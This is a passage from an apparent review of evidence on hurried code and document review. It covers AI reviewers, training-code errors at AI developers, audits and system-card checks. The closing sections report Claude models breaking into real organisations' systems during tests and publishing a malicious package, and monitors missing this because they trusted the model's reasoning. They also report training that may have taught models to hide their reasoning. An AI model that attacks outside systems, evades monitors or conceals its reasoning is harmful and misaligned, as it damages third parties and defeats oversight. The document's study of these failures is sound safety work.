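AI reviewers have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a test built from 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a known bug. Human reviewers had caught the bug in half of them and missed it in the other half. The AI could explore the project as it was at the time, but nobody told it that there was a bug. It passed if one of its first five comments identified the bug.

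The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9 percent of the bugs for about $3 per change. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 47.7 percent. Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed.

AI reviewers have some of the same weaknesses as people. They missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when the reviewer had to look elsewhere. The AI reviewers performed up to 25.5 percent worse at a large company, where 23 percent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, than in the open-source projects, where 46 percent were.

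Yang and colleagues estimate that people and AI would together catch 82.1 percent of the bugs. That figure adds the half that people had caught to the 64.2 percent of the other half that AI caught, so it depends on the test's even split between the two groups. It also assumes that people review as carefully with AI comments as without them.

An experiment with an older model, GPT-4, casts doubt on that assumption. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 professional developers review code on their own or starting from a prepared review. Those with a prepared review concentrated on the places it pointed to. They found more minor problems, but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time because they had to check the comments. Today's models write better comments, but that could make reviewers even less inclined to look elsewhere. Reading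 the change before opening the AI's comments might help, though this experiment didn't test it.

CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms, and the best model made about six comments per change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both missed defects and false alarms. They gave three newer Claude models 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort, which determine how much work it does before answering.

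| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the AI rejected the wrong changes in 205 of 495 reviews (41 percent) and the correct ones in 27 of 315 (9 percent). Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses an AI reviewer to block faulty code, so they had little reason to make the results look bad. But for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have checked for things the original request did not require.

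Because most changes are correct, a false alarm rate of 9 percent could make roughly half of an AI reviewer's rejections mistakes. About 17 percent of AI-written Django changes that pass the usual tests fail stricter ones. Of 1,000 such changes, 167 would then be wrong, and the reviewer would reject 69 of them, along with about 71 of the 833 correct ones. Among the changes it accepted, 11 percent would still be wrong. A person would have to check every rejection, and authors who had seen many false alarms might start to ignore correct rejections.

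Whether AI reviewers more often miss bugs or reject correct code varies with the task. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tested them on code that describes computer chips, found that they rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped most. The study also recommends combining different models rather than asking one model repeatedly.

Developers' opinions of an AI reviewer's comments are a poor guide to whether it catches defects. In *CR-Bench-v2* by Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), AI judges rated 78 percent of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but it found only 8.1 percent of the known defects. The best systems in that test, which used the older models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third. A team choosing an AI reviewer would learn more by testing it on old changes with known bugs.

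AI comments don't necessarily save people work either. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a company introduced an AI reviewer, human comments fell only from 0.31 to 0.28 per change, a difference that could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues add that changes in that study took longer to close on average. This fits the survey by Newman and colleagues, in which using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

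More computing power helps somewhat, but teams may be using it inefficiently. Developers in that survey rated running several AI agents or passes on one change as one of the more helpful ways to use AI. On CRBugBench, however, using several agents improved detection by up to 4.7 percent at more than five times the cost, while instructing a single agent to explore the code more thoroughly improved it by up to 5.8 percent and cost a tenth more.

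### Moving work to authors

Authors can do part of the reviewer's job before they ask for a review. Newman and colleagues asked developers which strategies they had used or seen others use, and which two of these had helped most. The last column below divides the second figure by the first, which shows roughly how often people who knew a strategy put it in their top two:

| Strategy | Used or seen | In top two | Top two, among those who knew it |
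|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain the purpose of the change and their decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Changes must be ready before review, for example by passing tests | 41% | 15% | 37% |
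| The tool blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| More people or hours go to reviewing | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Developers receive training in code review | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| Meetings or messages promote good reviewing habits | 22% | 3% | 14% |

Self-review ranks first in the survey partly because many respondents had tried it. Training and explanations by the code's author do better in the last column, though respondents who had seen only one or two strategies had little choice but to put those in their top two. These rankings are opinions, and Newman and colleagues didn't measure whether any strategy helped reviewers catch more defects.

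Some stronger evidence for self-review comes from the course that Kemerer and Paulk studied, where engineers who reviewed their own code slowly found more than half of its known defects. But those engineers had written every line, whereas an author who has barely read an AI agent's code may simply have another AI review it. If the reviewer then uses the same AI, the author and reviewer are likely to miss the same defects. One engineering manager interviewed for the survey asks authors to run the team's review agent before they submit a change, then runs it again himself to check whether they did. A repeat run adds little to what the agent found the first time.

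A written explanation helps the reviewer judge whether a change does what it should, which is hard to tell from the code alone. The same manager asks authors to keep a short plan with each change that describes the design and the reasons for it. But Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers missed a bug because they relied on a wrong description or comment. A human reviewer in a hurry might do the same, so the explanation is most useful if the reviewer checks it against the code. Written rules about the code have a similar drawback. One interviewee found that AI agents enforced old decisions far more strictly than anyone had intended.

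Smaller changes should help both human and AI reviewers, because both miss more defects in large ones. A size limit is easy to automate, but it can put a function and the code that calls it in separate changes, so authors should also have to make each change understandable on its own.

Requiring authors to read, test and explain their changes before review also slows the flow of new changes. With AI, an author can produce in minutes a large change that takes a colleague an hour to review. The requirement makes each change take longer to produce, and some changes that aren't worth the extra effort will never reach a reviewer. Managers who want as many changes as possible may dislike this, but it is probably the main way the requirement reduces reviewers' load.

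### Should a person approve every change?

All these remedies assume that people will go on reviewing at least some code. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that they no longer need to, because AI agents can achieve every stated goal of code review more cheaply and in greater volume. He says that having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end, since people can neither keep up nor provide real assurance. Some companies already develop software without human review. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, which instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and describe similar development at OpenAI.

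Newman and colleagues also cite opposing guidelines from Debian, a free operating system project, and OWASP, a software security foundation. These require human review of every change, both for security and to keep people responsible for the code. Houck also wants people to stay involved, but he emphasises what teams learn from reviewing. In research he describes, developers wanted AI to point out problems but not to make the final decision.

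Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, takes a position between the two. Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, wrote the essay in reply to Houck. She would reserve human review for changes that affect the basic design or security, could do widespread damage, or leave the team unsure. She argues that people learn more by designing and programming together than by reading finished code, and that teams should discuss whether to build something differently before anyone builds it.

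The defect data favor using an AI reviewer on every change and keeping human reviewers on risky ones. The best AI reviewer on CRBugBench found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. But it missed a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, and a larger share on company code, so removing people from risky changes would let some of those bugs through. Requiring a person to approve every change doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code, however. At the company that doubled its output target, the number of approvals without comments per reviewer roughly doubled, while the number of changes each reviewer commented on stayed almost the same.

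Data from Hajari and colleagues give some support to Houck's argument about learning. In their five projects, 80 percent of files were at risk from people leaving if only authors count as knowing a file, but 33 percent if reviewers count too. The lower figure assumes that everyone who reviews a file remembers it, which is doubtful for hurried reviews. Laycock expects pair programming to spread knowledge as well, but these data can't show whether it would.

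A large company could settle the question about defects with an experiment. It would randomly choose which changes also need human review after passing the tests and the AI review, then compare incidents and later repairs between the two groups over at least a year. Serious incidents are rare, so the experiment would need many changes. Suppose one change in 1,000 causes an incident without human review, and human review would prevent a fifth of these incidents. Each group would then need about 350,000 changes, according to the formula used for the reading-time experiment, adapted to proportions. RADAR handles the total of 700,000 in four weeks at its peak rate of 25,000 a day. A smaller company could instead plant known defects in changes and, before release, remove any that nobody caught.

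The experiment should report results separately for each level of risk. If human reviewers prevented hardly any incidents even among the riskiest changes, Monperrus would be right about defects. If they prevented many, but only among risky changes, the results would support sorting by risk, as Laycock and Meta do. The case for reviewing everything would be strongest if reviewers also caught serious defects in changes rated as safe.

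The company could test the argument about learning by checking months later how well each group of developers can explain or repair the code. But defect counts cannot determine who should answer for a failure, so Debian may reasonably want a named person responsible for every change even if AI finds more bugs. That person needs enough time to understand what they approve.

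## Hurried review of training code at AI developers

Some of the code changes that AI developers review affect training code, meaning the programs, settings and reward functions that determine how an AI model learns. No published study compares review speed with missed defects at a leading AI developer. The closest evidence comes from open-source AI projects, companies' statements about their own code, and two training errors that developers disclosed.

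### Review comments in open-source AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined changes to 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. A change counted as made with AI if it carried a trace such as a tool's signature. The table leaves out 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, and its second and fourth rows are derived from the monthly totals.

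| | Early 2024 | June 2026, made with AI | June 2026, other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 71% | 79% |
| Average length of a reviewed change | 366 lines | 772 lines | 603 lines |
| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

Review comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46 percent for changes made without it. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes made without AI, though a review here can be an approval with no comments. They reviewed a smaller share of the changes made with AI, and the difference seems to come from projects with many changes per contributor. Weighting each project by its number of regular contributors makes the share reviewed 78 percent for both groups.

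Comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Most of the fall in comments per thousand lines was due to changes growing longer, which is the same ratio problem as in the Cisco study.

Comments can also become rarer without reviewers paying less attention. AI reviewers may have dealt with the naming and layout problems that people used to comment on, and Bodkin and colleagues left AI comments out of these figures. The line counts include generated files and code copied from elsewhere, which hardly anyone reads. A reviewer who writes one long summary instead of commenting on particular lines adds nothing to the comment count.

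But reviewers may have been reading faster. A reviewer who spends half an hour on a 350-line change and half an hour on a 700-line one reads the longer change twice as fast, and might well write about as many comments on each. Bodkin and colleagues have no reading times, so they can't distinguish faster reading from the harmless explanations. They think the decline suggests reduced attention, and cite the link that McIntosh and colleagues found between review participation and later defects, but that finding did not replicate well.

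The two groups of changes also overlap. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17 percent of changes by the second quarter of 2026, but many tools leave no trace, so people probably wrote many of the "other" changes with AI too. This may be why comments fell in both groups.

The bulk accounts got the least review. People reviewed 20 percent of their changes in June 2026, down from about half in early 2024. But in the 332 projects active throughout, the share was still 44 percent, so much of the drop comes from projects that entered the data later.

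### What the companies say about their own code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar figures: 80 percent from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and 75 percent of new code from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

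Such shares depend on what a company counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90 percent of the company's code, but added that this was true of many teams, not all. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide share of merged lines at about 50 percent. Some engineers no longer write code. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he hadn't written any for more than two months, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*.

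All three companies say that people are still responsible for the code. Pichai says Google's engineers approve what AI writes. OpenAI said in December 2025 that its coding agent, Codex, reviews every internal change, and that engineers who use it get about 70 percent more changes merged. At another event, an OpenAI host said that humans remain responsible for every line that ships, and warned against relying on tests and code review to catch a model's mistakes. But Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

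OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday done by a person. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The paper gives no review figures. Stepping in shows that someone was following the work, but they may have looked only at the results.

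Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes code review in the most detail. People review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. These contain most of the nontrivial code used directly to develop models, but only some of the research code. Claude also checks proposed changes for common errors, security holes and mismatches between intended and actual behavior. Anthropic says this check matters mainly for infrastructure, because researchers merge their code less consistently. Some experimental code may therefore get no review, even when reviewers have enough time.

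The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In 2018, the median reviewer at Google spent 2.6 hours a week on reviews. Reading eight times as much code at the same speed would take about 21 hours a week. The burden may be smaller, since much of the new code may not matter much. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic says its research has become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Even so, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

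Anthropic estimates that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The estimate covers only failures that somebody noticed, which is a serious limitation for training code. Pereira and colleagues got similar results in their own test and conclude that AI should assist reviewers rather than decide what gets merged.

### Errors that raise no alarm

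Some faults in training code are obvious. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting.

Other faults let training run to the end. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the function scores the wrong thing, the program still runs as designed, and the developer gets a working model that has learned something slightly different from what was intended. The developer has no correctly trained copy to compare it with.

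An experiment with scientific code suggests that this kind of fault can easily pass automatic checks. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* describes an AI system that writes and reviews code for analysing astronomical data. In the 2026 experiment, researchers planted 65 defects in the code, and automatic checks stopped only 18. The AI reviewer caught 46 of the other 47, but it also rejected 40 of 69 sound changes. Astronomy code differs from model-training code, but both can run without errors and produce a plausible wrong number.

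The length of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose new code contains ten defects per thousand lines. A thousand-line change to an internal dashboard then has about ten defects, and if each costs $500 to fix, the total is $5,000. At the same rate, a one-line change to a reward function has about a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If a mistake means repeating a $1 million training run, the expected loss is $10,000. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would spend five hours on the dashboard change and 18 seconds on the reward function change.

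McCann's cost formula does not correct for this, because it counts only the missed defects that testing finds. In McCann's example, a missed defect adds 20 hours of work because testing finds them all. If testing found only 10 percent, the average would be 2 hours, less than the 4 hours needed to repair a defect found in inspection. Reading as fast as possible would then give the lowest total under the formula, because a defect that nobody finds adds no hours. To use the formula for training code, a developer would have to add an estimate of the harm that undetected errors do.

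### The reversed reward in GPT-2

OpenAI made such an error while training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue texts in ways that people liked. The version it used had 774 million parameters, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which is tiny by today's standards. The reward had two parts:

total reward = r − β·log(π/ρ)

Here r is a score based on human ratings. The second part, the KL penalty, compares how likely a text is under the model in training (π) with how likely it is under the original model (ρ), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model from drifting away from natural language into gibberish that scores well.

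*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a refactor, a reorganisation of code that is not meant to change what it does, reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept to natural language while it was trained towards the lowest ratings. The invented scores below show one way this can happen. Under each version of the reward, training favours the text with the highest total.

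| Text | Rating score (r) | Penalty (p) | Correct (r − p) | Whole reward reversed (−r + p) | Penalty reversed as well (−r − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly and fluent | 3 | 1 | **2** | −2 | −4 |
| Offensive but fluent | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | **2** |
| Gibberish | −2 | 10 | −12 | **12** | −8 |

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes a bug, introduced when code was refactored at OpenAI, that reversed the sign of the reward and so trained a model to write text that people would rate poorly. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit texts very low ratings, and by correctly following that instruction they soon taught the model to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. The paper suggests giving raters an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets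 any worker stop the assembly line.

To find this mistake by reading, a reviewer would have to know at each minus sign whether the number passed in from elsewhere was a reward or a cost. The stock program with the swapped shop and warehouse posed the same difficulty. Reading the faulty line for longer wouldn't necessarily help, but a short test might. It would give the reward code two equally natural texts, one that people liked and one that they disliked, and check that the first gets the higher total.

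The researchers were lucky that the result was so extreme. If the refactor had reversed only a minor part of the reward, such as a slight preference for short answers, they might never have noticed. Developers can disclose only the errors that somebody found, so the disclosed cases probably make training errors seem easier to notice than they are.

### Reasoning that leaked into the reward code

A more recent error affected three of Anthropic's models. These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can search it for signs of planned misbehaviour. If the reward code also receives this reasoning, training may favour reasoning that looks good, and the model may learn to omit whatever would lower its score.

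In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had passed the model's reasoning to the reward code in about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The error was confined to office tasks, tasks that involve using a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic considers it plausible that the error made the models somewhat better at hiding their reasoning, but doesn't know how large the effect was.

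*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points to a separate, earlier mistake of the same kind, which exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 percent of episodes for Opus 4.6. Redwood Research suspects that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them, though it admits that this is speculation.

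Redwood Research thinks that someone who looked at 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 percent of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 36 has a 95 percent chance. For an error in 0.01 percent of episodes, 100 inputs give a 1 percent chance, and a 95 percent chance takes about 30,000. To catch the error, the inspector also has to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there, and the sample has to include the affected tasks.

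Software could search for the rarer error. Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in recorded attempts and checking that the reward stays the same. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe what these errors did, but do not say whether anyone reviewed the faulty code or how long any review took, so neither case shows that hurried review was to blame.

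### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the people responsible for AI research understand it, instead of relying on signs such as approvals. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors with long-term access to the company choose a piece of work, such as a new training method, which may consist of hundreds of changes. They study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the team has to explain the design, the code's behaviour and the results without using AI to answer.

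At least one person has to be able to answer each important question, but nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge. The team passes, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fails. After a failure, the company can't release anything that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. A whole department can lose its permission to release after repeated failures.

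Bodkin and colleagues describe a fictional team whose program trains many versions of a model and passes on the best. The team leader tells the auditors that the program ignores training runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague discovers that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so it could pass on an unfinished version. The team fails the audit, even though someone had reviewed every change and all the automated tests had passed.

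The number of audits needed depends on how common such failures are. If a team would fail in a share f of cases, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99 percent chance requires 17 audits if the failure rate is 25 percent, and 90 if it is 5 percent. Random audits can therefore detect a widespread lack of understanding, but they are unlikely to hit one particular faulty reward function.

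Nobody has yet tried the idea at a leading AI developer. Teams might cram before the meeting, so they get little notice. Auditors who depend on the company for access or income might go easy on it, and companies in a race might weaken the rules. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection would be compulsory audits by outsiders the company doesn't choose. To avoid scapegoating individual engineers, a failure would have consequences for the organisation but wouldn't affect anyone's performance review.

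Bodkin and colleagues say nobody has shown AI review to be an adequate substitute for human review, though critics could also argue that AI should check the work because people can't keep up. They suggest a three-month trial of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. If the trial found few gaps, that could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits missed them.

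A more basic weakness is that people can understand their work and still get it wrong. In a second fictional case, an engineer repeats a test after a strange result and discards the first result without good reason. He passes because he can explain what he did. Likewise, a team could know what its reward function is for and still overlook a reversed sign. An audit could have exposed Anthropic's error if the auditors had picked one of the affected tasks and asked what the reward code receives, but inspecting the inputs would have been easier and more reliable.

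### Which earlier findings apply to training code

The findings about memory should apply with little change, because the reversed reward was probably a defect that depends on distant pieces of code. The same remedies make sense, such as showing a reward's definition next to the code that uses it.

Heavy load probably has similar effects on the review of training code, since reviewers with too many changes waiting have the same choices there as anywhere else. Long queues had a small effect at Mozilla, but even a small rise in missed errors could matter when a single error can affect a whole model. The cost of a training run does, however, give developers a strong reason to check their code before starting one, and nobody has measured whether that offsets the pressure on reviewers.

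Limits on lines reviewed per hour are useless for very small changes. Even at 100 lines an hour, half the usual recommendation, one line gets 36 seconds. The time a reviewer spends on the line should depend on where its inputs come from, which training runs use it and how anyone would notice a mistake. For a large refactor of training code, the case for slower reading is about as strong as it is for other software.

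A developer that sorts changes by risk would do better to send every change to reward functions and training data to a person, regardless of its score, as Meta does with code subject to financial-reporting rules. A silent training error may never cause a recorded incident, so a developer that used a risk score like Meta's, or judged its reviews by their revert rate, could easily class a one-line change to a reward function as safe.

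AI developers could measure how haste affects the review of their own training code. They could plant errors, such as a reversed sign or a leaked input, in copies of real changes, randomly assign reviewers different amounts of time, and count the errors they find. The faulty code would not have to enter a training run, and the experiment would mostly require a few hundred hours of reviewers' time.

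## Hurried review of evaluation results and safety documents

AI developers also have to check evaluation results and the system cards and risk reports that present them. Nobody has measured what share of the errors in these documents reviewers catch, or how hurrying changes that share. The closest evidence comes from NASA, whose engineers inspected requirements, designs and test plans much as they inspected code.

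### Document inspections at NASA

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's uncrewed planetary missions, adopted a version of Fagan's method in 1987. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops) examined 203 inspections from the first three years. Only 34 were of code, and the rest covered requirements, designs, test plans and test procedures. On average, five people inspected 35 pages and found 17 defects, four of them serious enough to make the system fail or miss a requirement.

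Teams at JPL found fewer defects per page when they covered more pages in one inspection. JPL limited meetings to two hours, so teams with more pages usually had to work faster. The decline was steeper for minor defects than for major ones.

Pace may explain only part of this decline. Kelly and colleagues plotted all document types together, even though their fitted curve gives about 1.7 defects per page for requirements and 0.3 for code. If the code inspections covered more pages, the graph would slope downward even if pace made no difference. The ratio problem from the Cisco study also applies here, with pages in place of lines.

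Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, returned to the question with records from 81 NASA projects. They compared inspections that kept to NASA's recommended number of pages per hour with those that did not:

| Date of inspection | Average defects found at the recommended rate | Average defects found outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 or earlier | 15.6 (115 inspections) | 7.4 (355 inspections) |
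| 1995 or later | 4.4 (23 inspections) | 4.1 (134 inspections) |

The difference in the newer data could easily be due to chance, though 23 inspections are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The second group also mixes teams that went too fast with teams that went too slowly. Across both periods combined, inspections at the recommended rate found more defects per page but fewer per hour of work, the same trade-off as in the invented 200-line review at the start.

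The data gave less support to the two-hour limit on meetings. The 36 inspections with longer meetings found more defects per page than the others, as we would expect if extra time helps and tiredness doesn't cancel out the benefit. However, some of the recorded times may combine several meetings.

Slower reading probably helps reviewers find defects in documents, as it does in code. But neither NASA's data nor Cisco's show how many defects a hurried team misses.

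### How a system card differs from a requirements document

A requirements document describes what a program should do, mostly in prose that no compiler can check. JPL's inspectors most often found statements that were unclear, illogical, incomplete or inconsistent, or that got the program's functions wrong. System cards and similar documents can have the same faults. In April 2026, three days after publishing a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its description of some red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard). The revised text makes clear that the red-teaming covered only one key component of the company's monitoring system. A careful reader who knew what the red team had done could have caught the error.

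A requirements document comes at the start of a project, and the designers, programmers and testers who then work from it may each run into a contradiction that the inspectors missed. A system card comes at the end, and a wrong score in it won't break anything that people build from it.

Much of the evidence for a system card's claims lies outside the document. A reviewer can find two contradictory requirements in a specification by reading it, because both are on the page. But a score of 53 percent in a system card looks the same whether or not the test worked, so reading more slowly does not help the reviewer tell.

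Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how specialist teams tested the model for dangerous abilities and summarised their findings. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the summary. The summary and the critique then went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided which safeguards the model needed. The process resembles an independent peer inspection, but Anthropic doesn't report how many hours the reviewers had.

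### The checks behind one number

Suppose a draft system card contains this claim: "The model cannot break into servers. It succeeded in only 5 of 50 tests." A reviewer has to check the task, the scoring code, the settings, the transcripts (full records of what the model wrote and did during each test), the statistics and the wording. The table shows what she might find at each step.

| What she checks | What she finds | Corrected result |
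|---|---|---|
| Task | Ten of the servers never started, so no one could have broken into them | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Scoring code | The program rejected three right answers because they ended with a space | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Settings | The test stopped after 30 minutes, and with four hours the model succeeds four more times | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Transcripts | In two of the successes, the model read the answer in a file that someone had left on the machine | 10 of 40 (25%) |
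| Statistics | With 40 tests, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 percent | 10 of 40, with that range |
| Wording | "Cannot" is wrong, because the model succeeded in a quarter of the tests | A weaker claim |

Only the last fault is visible in the draft. The others each produce a believable number, as silent errors in training code do. Some of the mistakes raise the result and others lower it, so a reviewer who stops early may make it less accurate. If she checked only the task, the scoring and the settings, she would report 30 percent instead of 25.

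Settings need particular attention because developers test several versions of a model during training. According to Anthropic, many of its dangerous-capability results for Opus 4.6 come from whichever version scored highest, while most other results describe the released model. Using the highest score is a cautious way to measure danger, but anyone comparing two scores has to know which version produced each.

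A hurried reviewer will probably skip the transcripts first, because they take the longest to read and the draft looks complete without them.

### Errors corrected after publication

Developers record some of their corrections in change logs at the front of their system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May, originally gave wrong results for Claude Code Impossible Tasks, a test in which a model faces programming tasks it can't properly complete. Anthropic published the correct results in August, in a document about its next model, and corrected the original card in September. Anyone who relied on the card before then could have used the wrong figures without knowing.

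Some of Opus 4.6's benchmark scores fell after Anthropic improved its program for detecting cheating, and the new version flagged cases that the first had missed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it flagged three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1 to 53.0 percent. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, the best single-agent score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. The program also flagged 11 answers from a team of agents. Anthropic blocked the leaked solutions and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight.

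These corrections are too small to affect a release decision, but they show that a scoring fault can remain until after publication even when the developer has built a check for it. A larger fault of the same kind would be no easier to see in the published results.

Another correction concerned Anthropic's commitment to write sabotage risk reports for all future "frontier models" more capable than Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 card had left out the word "frontier", which made the commitment sound broader than it was. A reviewer could have found the mistake by comparing the card with the original commitment.

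Anthropic does not attribute any of these errors to haste. A developer with a long change log may also check more carefully than one with an empty log.

### Test runs that nobody had read closely

A more serious error concerned internet access during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude had to break into simulated computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

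The earliest of these runs dated from April, but neither company noticed for about three months. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days later and, now that it knew what to look for, found all three incidents by the following day. Anthropic writes that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, but it doesn't say that a deadline stopped them.

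Anthropic does partly blame haste for mistakes in the investigation itself. In a September follow-up, it explained that it had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, Anthropic found these transcripts and, among them, a fourth incident that had happened in January.

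Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July, it had written that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, a claim based largely on what Claude had written in its reasoning. Researchers later reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the internet was real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation. It says it should have avoided such strong claims about the model's beliefs, but that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly.

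This is the clearest documented case of a developer linking an error in a safety document to time pressure. But waiting would also have had a drawback. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations four days after the review began, and the two it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. It could have warned them at once and published its explanation later, or published the facts in July without drawing conclusions about the models' motives.

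In a second search, Anthropic used software to scan roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. At 20 minutes each, people would have needed about three million hours to read the flagged transcripts, so some reliance on AI is unavoidable.

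False claims in the material under review can also mislead AI reviewers. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the malicious package case because they accepted Claude's reasoning that the environment was simulated. AI code reviewers have similarly missed bugs because they relied on incorrect comments in the code.

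Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, reports that monitors found other faults in the isolation of the company's test environments. Models had used some of these faults, but without compromising any outside system. The company also built a program that stops a test and alerts a person when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. For this kind of error, such an alarm is probably more useful than asking people to read faster or slower afterwards.

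### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

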